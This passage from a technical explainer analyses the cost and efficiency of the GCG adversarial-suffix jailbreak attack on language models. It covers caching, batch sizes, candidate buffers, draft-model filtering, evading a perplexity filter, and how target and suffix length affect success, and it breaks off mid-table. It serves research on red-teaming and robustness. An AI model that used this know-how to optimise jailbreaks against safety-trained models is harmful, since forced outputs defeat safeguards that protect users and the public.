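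Wang and colleagues found that raising the search width from 16 to 64 on Llama 3 8B lengthened the run from 40 to 141 minutes but left peak memory at 40.8 gigabytes. They attribute the constant peak to their method of storing the shared part of the prompt and to the large arrays needed for the gradient and the loss. They also processed candidates in groups of 16, which would itself help keep the peak constant.

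### Savings that leave the search unchanged

All candidates for one request begin with the same text. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the suffix doesn't affect the intermediate results for the earlier text. Prefix caching stores these results, called keys and values, and reuses them for every candidate. The model still has to process the suffix and everything after it, including the target.

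If 50 of the 100 tokens in the worked example come before the suffix, caching halves the computation to about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Caching helps most when the request is long and the target is short, and it helps little when the adjustable tokens are near the start of the prompt, because most of the text then has to go through the model again. The lower figure from Beyer and colleagues corresponds to about 40 tokens per candidate, assuming that all 512 candidates ran.

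Wang and colleagues timed GCG on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using two A100 GPUs, 500 steps and a search width of 64. The requests averaged 78 tokens and the targets 93. Caching cut the time to attack Llama 2 7B on the whole set from 221 minutes to 142, making it 1.56 times as fast. The FLOPs formula gives a ratio of about 1.7. Across the five models they tested, their version of caching made GCG 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast.

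Ordinary caching can use a lot of memory because it copies the stored results for every candidate. On Llama 2, it raised peak memory use from 35 to 100 gigabytes. The version by Wang and colleagues stores one copy and expands it for one layer at a time, which brought the peak down to 30 gigabytes with no loss of speed. On a set of longer prompts, ordinary caching ran out of memory, while their version finished in 206 minutes, compared with 363 minutes without caching.

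At high numerical precision, caching did not change the model's outputs. In the 16-bit format that Wang and colleagues used for their main experiments, it could cause tiny rounding differences. These could change which of two nearly equal candidates the attack selected, so a cached run may end with a different suffix. But ten further pairs of runs showed no significant difference in success rates.

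Geiping and colleagues also store the loss of every suffix they measure, so they never compute it twice. This saves time only when the search returns to an earlier suffix, and using that time to measure new candidates would change the search.

Stopping at the first success can save much more computation. *nanoGCG* has an option for this, off by default, that ends the run once the most probable token at every target position is the correct one. A run that succeeds at step 100 of 500 then uses a fifth of the full computation. Runs that never succeed still use all of it, so the saving is largest on vulnerable models. If half the runs succeed at step 100 and the rest fail, the average computation falls by 40%.

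A search that stops at the first success may end with a suffix that barely works. Suppose each token of a ten-token target is the most probable choice, with a probability of 50%. A model that always writes its most probable token will produce the target, but a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will produce it only about once in a thousand tries. Continuing the search is therefore useful when the string needs to work on a model that samples.

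### Reported run times

We can convert FLOPs into minutes using the timings by Wang and colleagues. With caching, they measured 1.6 million candidates on Llama 2 in 142 minutes, or about 190 per second on the two cards. By the formula, that is roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. At this rate, the worked example would take about 20 minutes without caching and 10 minutes with half its tokens cached. Their run without caching gives nearly the same number of FLOPs per second, so FLOPs predict running time quite well when the hardware and code stay the same.

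Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. *AttnGCG* (2024), which introduces a variant of GCG that also steers the model's attention, reports about 15 minutes for 500 steps with prefix caching. It uses 256 candidates and a shortlist of 128, both half the original values. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reports 81 minutes for standard GCG on Llama 2 7B, compared with 2.5 minutes for its own continuous method. The 81 minutes probably cover 2,000 steps, but the paper doesn't name the hardware or state how many candidates and requests the timed run used. Its smaller tests used 128 candidates and 25 training requests. If the timed run also used 25 requests, it could have required 25 times as much work as a run with one request.

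Software settings also affect how long a run takes. Wang and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic took about eight times as long as the 16-bit format, with no measurable effect on success. *nanoGCG* runs 250 steps by default, half the original number, and one example in its documentation uses a search width of 64.

Two runs with equal FLOPs can take very different amounts of time. Candidates within a step don't depend on one another, so eight GPUs could evaluate 64 each and finish the step up to eight times as fast. The steps themselves have to run in order, because each one starts from the suffix the previous step chose. With enough hardware, a search with more candidates per step and fewer steps therefore finishes sooner for the same FLOPs.

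## What happens when fewer candidates are tried at each step?

With fewer candidates, each step uses less computation but is less likely to include a swap that lowers the loss. When no swap does, standard GCG still adopts the best candidate in the batch, so the suffix gets worse. A search that keeps its best strings from earlier steps works better with small batches. In one set of tests on Llama 2, evaluating 60 to 100 candidates per step instead of 512 lowered the success rate from 87% to between 75% and 85%.

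### The chance of finding an improvement

Suppose that a share q of the swaps on the shortlists would lower the loss. GCG draws its candidates independently, so the probability that a step with B candidates includes at least one improvement is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^B$$

Early in a run, improvements may be fairly common. If q, the share of shortlisted swaps that would help, is 0.5%, that is about 26 of the 5,120. Later, when the search has made the easy gains, q might be only 0.05%, which leaves two or three. Both values of q are illustrative and were not measured.

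| Candidates per step | Chance of an improvement, q = 0.5% | Candidates per improving step, q = 0.5% | Chance of an improvement, q = 0.05% | Candidates per improving step, q = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 555 | 23% | 2,270 |
| 128 | 47% | 270 | 6% | 2,060 |
| 64 | 27% | 233 | 3% | 2,030 |
| 32 | 15% | 216 | 2% | 2,020 |

At the lower value of q, about 113 steps of a 500-step run would yield an improvement with 512 candidates per step, compared with only about 16 steps with 64 candidates.

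The model is crude because it assumes q is fixed, though in a real run q changes whenever the suffix does, and because it counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. The second simplification understates the benefit of large batches. At a q of 0.5%, a batch of 512 contains 2.6 improvements on average, and GCG takes the best of them.

### How small batches make the search drift

If each of 64 candidates has a 0.05% chance (q) of lowering the loss, about 31 steps in 32 contain no improvement. In those steps the loss usually rises, and the next step starts from a worse suffix.

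The loss shouldn't rise forever, because a worse suffix is easier to improve. q rises with the loss until gains and setbacks roughly cancel out. If they are about equal in size, this happens when half the steps find an improvement. By the formula, a search with 512 candidates reaches that point when about 7 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps would still help, compared with about 55 for a search with 64 candidates. So the narrow search stalls at a higher loss, with many useful swaps still available, and running it for longer won't fix this.

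A larger batch is also more likely to include the unchanged suffix by chance, because a token can be drawn as its own replacement. The loss can't rise in a step where that happens. If every current token were on its own shortlist, one draw in 256 would leave the suffix unchanged. A batch of 512 would then include the unchanged suffix 87% of the time, and a batch of 64 only 22% of the time. The real chances are lower, since many current tokens won't be on their shortlists.

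Even if the search drifts to a worse string, Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG* returns the best string it found during the run. But the steps spent drifting still use up the budget.

### Keeping the best strings

The simplest remedy is to keep the current suffix unless a candidate beats it. This makes failed steps less wasteful, because consecutive failures test swaps from the same suffix. Eight failed steps in a row with 64 candidates each test as many swaps as one failed step with 512. The gradient also stays the same until the suffix changes, so the software can reuse it.

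A buffer of several good strings also lets the search continue from a different string when it gets stuck. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for attacks on remote models, where the attacker pays for every measurement and can afford only small batches. Each step takes the best string out of the buffer and measures variants of it. Any variant that beats the worst string in the buffer replaces it. If no variant beats the second-best string, the next step starts from that string.

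The string has to be taken out because the search would otherwise keep returning to it until something better turned up, and the other strings would never be used. But when batches are small, removing it may make the search miss a good swap. With 64 candidates, the search drops its best string after testing about 1% of the shortlisted swaps.

Hayase and colleagues found that the buffer also let them stop evaluating some candidates early. The loss is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each target token. Once a candidate's running total exceeds the loss of the worst string in the buffer, the candidate can't enter the buffer, so the remaining terms don't need to be computed. This cut the cost of their attack by about 30%, because they had to query the service separately for each target token. An attacker running the model locally gets all the terms from one pass, so stopping early would save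 little.

Thompson and Sklar took their buffer from this attack. *nanoGCG* offers one too, but leaves it off by default to match the original algorithm.

### Fewer candidates or more steps?

Cutting the search width from 512 to 64 while keeping 500 steps reduces the budget to about an eighth, so a worse result would not be surprising. Trying 64 candidates per step for 4,000 steps uses roughly the same budget as the standard run, so comparing those two runs shows whether taking more steps with fewer candidates each makes better use of the computation.

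The probability model partly answers this question for a search that keeps its current string when a step fails. At a q of 0.5%, the 4,000 small steps would find about 1,100 improvements, while the 500 large steps would find about 460. The large steps would make more progress only if their improvements averaged at least 2.4 times the size. At a q of 0.05%, the counts are nearly equal, at 126 and 113, so the choice hardly matters. Small batches should therefore help most early in a run, when a large batch often contains several improvements and the search can use only one.

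This agrees with the experience of Thompson and Sklar, who often use fewer candidates than their hardware could handle because two small steps tend to lower the loss faster than one large step, especially early on. They offer this as a practical tip, without measurements. Their search also differs from GCG in that it has a buffer and takes replacement tokens from a language model's predictions instead of a gradient shortlist.

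Small batches have some overhead. The extra gradients add little computation, but Thompson and Sklar point out that a graphics card tests the most candidates per second when the batch fills its memory.

The clearest test of search width comes from an attack on a neural network that identifies file types, rather than on a chat model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Magika. Gmail used Magika to send attachments to the right malware scanner, so a misidentified file could go to the wrong one. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, and the attack alters a few of them. The gradient indicates which bytes to change and whether to raise or lower them, and the search then tests random values for those bytes.

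In a test by Nasr and colleagues, the attack worked better with more candidates per step, but the returns diminished at 8,192 (2¹³). They appear to have varied only the number of candidates, so runs with more candidates also had larger search budgets. The test therefore doesn't show how best to divide a fixed budget between candidates and steps.

The batch size of 8,192 doesn't carry over to language models either. Each byte has 255 possible replacements, which gives about 390,000 single-byte changes across the bytes Magika reads. A batch of 8,192 covers about 2% of those changes, while GCG's 512 candidates cover 0.08% of the possible swaps in a 20-token suffix for Llama 2. The general pattern is more likely to carry over. Once most steps find an improvement, extra candidates can only provide a slightly better one.

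Nasr and colleagues say returns diminish because the gradient already highlights the most important changes. Comparing the attack with one that picks changes at random would test this explanation. The researchers describe such an attack, because real criminals may not use gradients, but their discussion of it includes no success rates.

### Choosing the position first

Hayase and colleagues reduced the number of candidates by choosing a position before choosing the token to insert there. At each step, they test one replacement at every position and pick the position where the loss falls most. They then test more replacements at that position only. With 20 positions, the first round takes 20 measurements, and they report that the second round can be much smaller than GCG's usual batch without reducing success.

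In tests on Vicuna 7B with exact strings as targets, the new search needed about half as many loss measurements as the original GCG to reach a given success rate.

AutoPrompt also changes one position at a time and did much worse than GCG in the 2023 comparison, but it chooses the position without measuring any swaps there. A single trial is a noisy guide, because many other tokens may work at a position where one fails. Still, it seems to give enough information to make concentrating on one position worthwhile.

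### What is the gradient shortlist worth?

Hayase and colleagues also ran their search without a gradient, drawing replacement tokens at random. This version still beat the original GCG by about 30%. The version with a gradient needed about half of GCG's measurements, so the gradient saves roughly a third of the measurements in this search, which is useful but much less than the method's name might suggest.

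A shortlist can make the attack less successful if it comes from a model other than the target. In another test, Hayase and colleagues used one model to filter the candidates and the target model to measure those that remained. When Vicuna 7B was both the filter and the target, the attack made it produce 79.1% of the strings exactly. When the larger Vicuna 13B did the filtering instead, the rate fell to 38.8%, even though the two models belong to the same family.

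In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues report that removing the gradient improved an attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a perplexity filter. The filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, including most GCG suffixes. The attack builds on I-GCG, a GCG variant by Jia et al., and targets the model and filter together. They ran it on 50 AdvBench requests with 512 candidates per step and up to 100 steps, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

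| Candidate selection | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gradient | 90% | 88% | 86% | 88.0% |
| With the gradient | 42% | 82% | 4% | 42.7% |

The filter probably explains much of this difference. It only accepts or rejects a text, so it has no useful gradient, and the shortlist reflects only the chat model's loss. Many of the shortlisted tokens may therefore produce text that the filter rejects. Random draws don't have this bias. The result is good evidence against relying on a shortlist that ignores part of the system under attack, but it doesn't show that the shortlist hurts when there is no filter.

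The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because success with the gradient ranged from 4% to 82%. The attack uses the suffix from one request as the starting point for the next, so the 50 results in each run aren't independent. An early good or bad suffix can affect many later requests. When Chen and colleagues removed this warm start and began every request from the same suffix, the attack without the gradient succeeded far less often, only 36.0% of the time.

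Allowing a longer search of up to 500 steps raised the success rate without the gradient from 88.0% to 99.3%. Even random candidates can therefore be enough to break this defence, as long as the attacker evaluates many of them and starts from a good suffix.

### Filtering candidates with a smaller model

An attacker can also use a cheaper model to narrow down the candidates before testing them on the target model. Hayase and colleagues did this when attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI offered only as a paid service. At each step, they scored 8,192 candidates with Mistral 7B on their own hardware and sent only the best 32 to OpenAI. Spending at most 20 cents on each target string, they made GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct output 86.0% of 574 strings exactly.

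Much of the success with small batches came from the starting text, and they rarely worked from a poor one. The initial prompt repeated the target as many times as would fit, and this alone worked for 28% of the strings. When the search started from random tokens instead, it succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, apply the same idea to models that the attacker can run locally. Their method, probe sampling, adjusts how many candidates it keeps according to how well the two models agree. The small model is the draft model, usually GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Each step works as follows:

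1. The draft model scores all 512 candidates.
2. The target model scores 32 of them, chosen at random. These are the probe set.
3. The software compares how the two models rank the probe set and computes an agreement score, α, between 0 and 1.
4. It keeps the (1 − α) × 512 / R candidates that the draft model ranks best. R is normally 8.
5. The target model scores these as well, and the search adopts the best candidate that the target model has scored in either group.

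With GPT-2 as the draft model, the average agreement was 0.45, so step 4 keeps about 35 candidates. The target model therefore scores at most 67 candidates instead of 512. GPT-2 has less than 2% as many parameters as Llama 2 7B, so scoring all 512 candidates with GPT-2 adds about as much computation as nine evaluations by the target model.

On Llama 2, this cut the average time per step from 9.2 seconds to 2.6 for AdvBench behaviours, making each step 3.5 times as fast. Zhao and colleagues also combined it with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse string, but less often as the run goes on. Together, the two changes made each step 5.6 times as fast. Gray Swan AI measured a speed-up of up to 2.9 times with *nanoGCG* and compares this with the 5.6 figure. The 3.5 figure is a fairer comparison because *nanoGCG* has no annealing option.

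More surprisingly, success on Llama 2 also rose, from 69% to 81% on behaviours and from 57% to 69% on exact strings. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter adds useful randomness to a greedy search, but one of their own tests casts doubt on this. When the probe set includes all 512 candidates, the target model scores them all and the search picks the best, as in standard GCG. Yet this version succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 66% for their GCG baseline on the same 100 validation items. The filter can't explain that gap, which may come from other differences in the code or from chance.

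A better way to judge the filter is to compare versions of probe sampling. Zhao and colleagues varied R, α and the size of the probe set, always with 500 steps. The table groups their 15 settings by the approximate number of candidates the target model scored per step. Where α was not fixed, that number is based on GPT-2's average agreement.

| Candidates scored by the target model | Number of settings | Success rate |
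|---|---|---|
| 36–51 | 5 | 60–72% |
| 58–96 | 4 | 75–85% |
| 102–314 | 5 | 76–86% |
| 512 | 1 | 87% |

Success drops most clearly when the target model scores about 50 candidates or fewer. Above that, the differences are small, and with 100 items per setting, a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance. Three alternative agreement formulas, which barely changed the time per step, gave success rates of 70% to 79%, so the standard setting's 85% may have been partly luck. Zhao and colleagues also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is a fairly easy test to pass.

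These results would say little about plain GCG with small batches if GPT-2 were good at picking out the best candidates. But it may not have been. The formula for agreement on a probe set of n candidates is

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between the two models' ranks for candidate i. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score 0, so unrelated rankings score about 0.5. If the reported averages follow this formula, GPT-2's score of 0.45 means that its ranking was no better than chance. The filter would then be close to a random sample, and the table would be a rough test of smaller search widths at a fixed number of steps.

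The results for other draft models also suggest that agreement isn't what makes the method work. Flan-T5 had the highest average agreement, at 0.61, but the lowest success rate, at 57%. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement, at 0.35, and the highest success rate, at 91%. This may be partly because low agreement makes the method keep more candidates for the target model to score.

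### Changing several tokens at once

Haize Labs, an AI testing company, promoted its Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG) attack as a 38-fold speed-up. Gray Swan AI credits Haize Labs with two options in *nanoGCG*: a buffer of past strings and candidates that change several positions at once.

Changing several positions at once makes sense at the start of a run, when most of the suffix is filler and many replacements would help. A candidate with four new tokens can then make four improvements with only one measurement. Later, most replacements do harm. If each has a 0.5% chance of helping, independently of the others, the chance that two random replacements both help is only 1 in 40,000. It would therefore make sense to change fewer positions as the run goes on.

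Reducing the number of candidates over the run is harder to justify. Improvements become rarer, so a small batch late in the run will usually contain none, and the search will depend on its buffer to avoid drifting. Thompson and Sklar's advice instead favors small batches early on.

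## Why are long targets harder to force, and how does the cost grow?

A long target is harder to force because the model must produce every token correctly. When Hayase and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with 20-token prompts, they forced 97.9% of the target strings that were 20 tokens or shorter, but seldom succeeded with longer ones. A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to adjust, but each candidate takes more computation to evaluate and the search has more positions to cover. If the suffix and the target both double in length, a search step that covers each position as thoroughly takes about four times as much computation.

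### Every token has to be right

The probability of the whole target is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the target gets longer. The table shows this effect for several lengths, up to 44 tokens, the length of the longest string in AdvBench.

| Target length | Chance of the whole target at 0.9 per token | Probability per token that gives the whole target an even chance |
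|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 73% | 79.4% |
| 10 tokens | 35% | 93.3% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 96.6% |
| 44 tokens | 1% | 98.4% |

These figures are for a model that samples its tokens. In most of the experiments below, the model always writes its most probable token, so each target token only has to rank first. The chances still multiply. If each token had a 90% chance of ranking first, independently of the others, all 44 would rank first about 1% of the time.

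In ordinary prose, the first few words make the next ones easier to predict, so if an attack forces the start of a sentence, the model may produce much of the rest without further search. This doesn't work for a row of random digits, because the earlier digits don't make the later ones easier to predict.

GCG's loss can also be misleading for long targets, because it adds up the losses of the individual tokens, and the total can be low even when one token is very unlikely. Suppose one suffix gives nine tokens of a ten-token target a probability of 0.99 and the tenth only 0.01. The loss is 4.70, and the attack almost certainly fails. A second suffix gives all ten tokens a probability of 0.6, so a model that always writes its most probable token will produce the whole target. GCG would still rank the first suffix higher, because the second has a loss of 5.11.

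Thompson and Sklar reduce this problem by setting a floor under each token's loss, so the search gains nothing from raising a token's probability above 0.6. With that floor, the two suffixes in the example score 9.20 and 5.11, and the search picks the one that works.

### A swap can help one token and hurt another

Changing one suffix token can affect the probability of every token in the target. If a swap raises the probability of the first digit in a target from 0.3 to 0.6, the loss falls by 0.69. If the same swap also cuts the probability of the third digit from 0.5 to 0.2, that adds 0.92 to the loss, and the suffix is worse overall. A longer target has more tokens whose probability a swap can lower.

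There is good evidence that the tokens of a successful attack depend heavily on one another. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to make Vicuna and Llama 2 write 800 ordinary and toxic texts word for word. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked on the 7-billion-parameter models. The changes were random, so they probably did more damage than swaps from a gradient shortlist would. Still, when a prompt already produces most of a target, each further swap could undo much of that progress.

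A rough calculation shows how scarce good swaps can become. Suppose that a swap raises the loss of each target token by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that its effects on different tokens are independent and normally distributed. Over H tokens, the average rise is 0.1H, but the standard deviation is only 0.2√H because some of the variation cancels out. The share of swaps that lower the total loss is then

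$$q = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.1H}{0.2\sqrt{H}}\right) = \Phi\left(-0.5\sqrt{H}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 13% for a 5-token target, 1.3% for 20 tokens and 0.08% for 40.

The inputs to this calculation are invented. The independence assumption also probably makes the decline look too steep, because a swap that shifts the reply towards the right topic or language can make many target tokens more likely at once.

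### How fast success falls

Cherepanova and Zou give the clearest figures for plain GCG. They used 20-token prompts, ran each search for 1,000 steps with 256 candidates per step, and counted a success only if the reply contained the exact target. For targets of up to 10 tokens, GCG succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama 2 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on Vicuna-7B and less than 10% on Llama 2 7B.

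Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Llama 2 7B from 40% to 67% for opening sentences of Wikipedia articles and from 29% to 47% for news headlines.

The kind of text matters as well as its length:

| Source of the target | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic strings from AdvBench | 81% | 55% |
| Opening sentences from Wikipedia | 66% | 40% |
| News headlines | 40% | 29% |
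| Opening sentences of company emails | 35% | 20% |
| Random tokens | below 3% | below 3% |

(The figure for random tokens is for the experiment as a whole, which had no separate results for each model.)

Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a text is easier to force if the model already assigns it a fairly high probability. The sources with higher success rates did contain more probable text on average, but the researchers found no clear trend among individual texts. A more convincing comparison kept length constant by running GCG on the same 60 texts about Harry Potter, using both Llama 2 7B and a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. Success fell from 66% on the original to 36% on the retrained model, which also gave the texts a lower probability.

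A success rate for "exact strings" means little unless we know how long the strings are and what kind of text they contain. The toxic strings were easier to force than the headlines, even though both models had some safety training. Safety training apparently does little to prevent forced outputs when the prompt looks nothing like a normal request.

### A longer prompt or a better start?

Hayase and colleagues suggest two reasons why success dropped once the target was longer than their 20-token prompt. The prompt may have too few tokens to encode a longer target. Or the starting text may be too weak, because their attack fills the prompt with repeated copies of the target, and the prompt can't hold even one full copy of a longer target.

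They attacked the 39 failed strings longer than 20 tokens again, using 40-token prompts, which were long enough to hold any string in the set, and doubling the spending limit from $1 to $2 per string. All 39 attacks succeeded, at an average cost of $0.41. Doubling the prompt length roughly doubles the price of each query, so the higher limit bought about as many queries as before. A longer search therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement.

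The longer, 40-token prompts worked in the rerun. This may have been because they had more tokens to adjust or because they could hold a complete copy of the target. The rerun doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but running the 40-token attack from a random start would help.

Copying seems to explain much of the success, since the starting copies solved 28% of the strings before any search, while random starts rarely succeeded. Hayase and colleagues attribute the immediate successes to the model's tendency to continue a repetition in its input. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is built to continue text rather than to chat, which probably makes this easier.

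Copying is a shortcut because it needs only about one prompt token per target token, and the attacker doesn't have to discover an encoding. But it shows only that the model will repeat text the attacker already has, and it isn't always reliable. Cherepanova and Zou compared GCG's prompts with a plain instruction to repeat the target sentence, using Wikipedia sentences as targets. On Vicuna-7B, the instruction gave a lower average loss per token than GCG's prompts, 0.09 against 0.26. On Llama 2 7B, it gave a higher one, 1.9 against 0.60, perhaps because that model tends to begin with a remark of its own.

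GCG can also write part of the target into the prompt by itself. Thompson and Sklar found that this often happened when the target was an affirmative opening. On Llama 2, these prompts were especially likely to produce the opening and then a refusal, so the loss was low but the attack failed.

But copying doesn't explain all of GCG's successes. The prompts that Cherepanova and Zou found shared only about 2 of their 20 tokens with the target, and prompts that shared more weren't significantly more successful. Some worked through association. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained pieces of the word "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets.

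### The digit-string grid

Random digits are a cleaner test of target length because the model can't predict them from earlier digits or from its training data. Geiping and colleagues had already forced a model to output a 15-digit number with a 256-token suffix. They then varied the length of each and measured success for every combination.

Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can make a model produce any behaviour to which it gives a non-zero probability. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Geiping and colleagues were looking for practical support for this result, and they expected the number of suffix tokens needed to grow in proportion to the number of digits in the target.

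The grid broadly supports this, since longer numbers needed longer suffixes. The required suffix length may even grow faster than the target length, which would limit how much text an attacker can force within a model's context window, the most text it can process at once. But the random search made the data noisy, and Geiping and colleagues warn that the shape of the curve depends strongly on the quality of the search. Their success score also gives credit for partial matches, so the grid doesn't show how often the model wrote the whole number correctly.

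### Counting the attacker's bits

A simpler pattern appears when the attacker can adjust the numbers inside the model directly. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, added a perturbation to the vectors that represent the first *a* tokens of the input, just after the embedding table. This is an attack with soft tokens, so ordinary gradient descent works. The targets were strings of random tokens, and Fort recorded the length at which the success rate fell to 50%. This length grew in proportion to the number of vectors under attack:

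$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant κ is the number of target tokens that one vector can control. In the research group EleutherAI's open Pythia models, κ ranged from 24 in the smallest model tested, with 70 million parameters, to well over 100 in one with 1.4 billion.

Larger models generally have longer vectors, so Fort also compared the information going in with the information coming out. If each vector has d numbers of p bits each, the attacker controls dp bits per vector. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V entries takes log₂V bits. The number of input bits needed per output bit, which Fort calls the attack resistance, is therefore

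$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

In the smallest Pythia model, each vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits, and controls 24.2 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits. That is 21.7 input bits per output bit. This ratio stayed between 15 and 25 across the five Pythia models, which differ 40-fold in size. It was higher in the three other models Fort tested, reaching 49 in Microsoft's Phi-1.

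A token attack is weaker than a vector attack because the attacker has far fewer bits to work with. Choosing a token gives the attacker about 15.6 bits, compared with 8,192 for a vector. Based on bits alone, a token should control about 0.2% as much of the output as a freely chosen vector. Fort measured about 0.5%, which means that the attacker needed roughly 8 input tokens for each target token. Each bit of a token attack was therefore more effective than each bit of a vector attack. Fort finds this unsurprising because the model was trained on real tokens and never on arbitrary vectors.

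The figure of 8 attack tokens per target token comes from one small model and a weak search. Fort's token search went through the positions once, from first to last, trying every vocabulary entry at each and keeping the best. The best token at an early position may change once the later ones are in place, so a better search might need fewer tokens. The search also covered only targets of one, two and four tokens, which needed about 12, 17 and 33 attack tokens. But the result fits the failure of 20-token GCG prompts on random strings, since at that rate 20 attack tokens would control only two or three target tokens.

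Fort's work also casts doubt on one explanation for the fall in success. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first tokens of the reply, because each later token also depends on those already written. If distance from the prompt were the main problem, Fort's attack should have weakened as more text separated it from the target. On the smallest Pythia model, it lost no visible strength with up to 100 tokens in between, more than twice the length of the longest AdvBench string. Conflicts between target tokens therefore look like a better explanation than distance, though a vector attack on a tiny model is only indirect evidence about GCG.

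### How short can a prompt be?

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, instead looked for the shortest prompt that elicits a given text. They define the adversarial compression ratio as the text's length in tokens divided by the prompt's. If a 20-token quotation needs only a 5-token prompt, the ratio is 4. They count a text from the training data as memorised if its ratio is above 1, because the prompt is then too short to spell out the text and the model must supply the rest.

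Their procedure runs GCG repeatedly:

1. Start with five random tokens and run GCG for up to 200 steps.
2. If the model produces the exact text, start again with one token fewer.
3. If it doesn't, start again with five tokens more, and raise the step limit by 20%.
4. Stop when the lengths that worked and the lengths that failed meet, or when the prompt reaches a maximum length.

On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, 47% of a set of famous quotations had ratios above 1. Schwarzschild and colleagues then had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotations, and only 11% of the paraphrases had ratios above 1, so the model had mostly stored the exact wording rather than the idea. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data fell between the famous quotations and unseen text. The researchers never found a prompt shorter than the target for random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, or for news sentences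 published after the model's training.

Almost no random string can be compressed into a shorter suffix that makes the model write it, because there are too few shorter suffixes. With the rest of the input fixed, a model that always writes its most probable token gives exactly one reply to each suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000, suffixes of 20 tokens can therefore produce at most 32,000²⁰ different replies, but there are 32,000²¹ strings of 21 tokens. At most one in 32,000 of those strings can come from a 20-token suffix, however good the search is. This doesn't rule out any particular text. For example, a model can easily have learned to complete a famous quotation from two words.

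GCG may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower bound. A ratio below 1 may mean the search failed, which matters more for the unseen news sentences than for random strings. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the tests with random search in place of GCG. Random search performed slightly worse but gave the same overall pattern, so the results don't seem to be caused by GCG's use of gradients.

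The procedure takes much longer when it has to try long prompts. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, it took a few minutes on one RTX A4000 card when the text was highly compressible, but several hours when it had to try very long prompts, and about ten hours in the worst case. These times include the failed attempts at shorter lengths.

### When does a longer suffix help?

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on suffix length. Thompson and Sklar started their search from prompts of different lengths and ran it until the loss stopped improving. Longer prompts reached a lower loss, averaged over five runs at each length. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found that suffixes of about 25 tokens worked best on Google's Gemma-7B. Longer suffixes gave a worse loss and a lower success rate.

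The difference in search budget can explain this. Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search, which changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place and keeps the change if it makes the first target token more probable. Each iteration measures one candidate, so the 1,000 iterations allowed in their test of suffix lengths give fewer measurements than two standard steps of GCG. That budget allows 40 changes per position for a 25-token suffix and fewer than 17 for a 60-token suffix. Both figures are somewhat higher in practice because each change covers several tokens. If the search is still improving when the budget runs out, a short suffix will have an advantage, even if a longer one would eventually do better.

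In principle, the best long suffix should be at least about as good as the best short one, since it can contain the short one and fill the remaining positions with harmless tokens, but it is hard to find. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attribute their result to the difficulty of the search rather than to a weakness of long suffixes. In their main attacks, they kept the suffix at 25 tokens but allowed up to 10,000 iterations.

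Long suffixes have a second drawback when the aim is to make a model comply with a request. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that suffixes of around 60 tokens often led the model to answer an unrelated request. These runs had the lowest success rate even though their average loss wasn't the worst. A more thorough search wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the loss covers only the first word of the reply.

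Thompson and Sklar's results also need caution, because their loss combines the strength of the attack with how natural the prompt reads, and a longer prompt may simply read more naturally. Their experiment shows that length improves the combined score, but not how much of the gain comes from a stronger attack.

The search budget should therefore grow with the suffix. Schwarzschild and colleagues noticed that longer prompts usually need more steps, so their 20% rule raises the step limit as the prompt gets longer. Going from 5 to 40 tokens makes the prompt 8 times as long but multiplies the step limit by only about 3.6, from 200 to about 717. Over the whole run, each position in the long prompt gets less than half as many tries as each position in the short one.

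### Length and search width together

A longer suffix also means fewer candidates per position. With 512 candidates per step, each position gets an average of 25.6 in a 20-token suffix and 12.8 in a 40-token one.

The table compares a 20-token suffix and target with a 40-token suffix and target on a 7-billion-parameter model. It leaves out the template, the request and the small amount of compute needed for the gradient. The last column uses the invented swap effects from the earlier calculation, so the comparison between rows matters more than the exact percentages.

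| Suffix and target | Candidates per step | Tries per position | FLOPs per step | Chance that a step finds an improvement |
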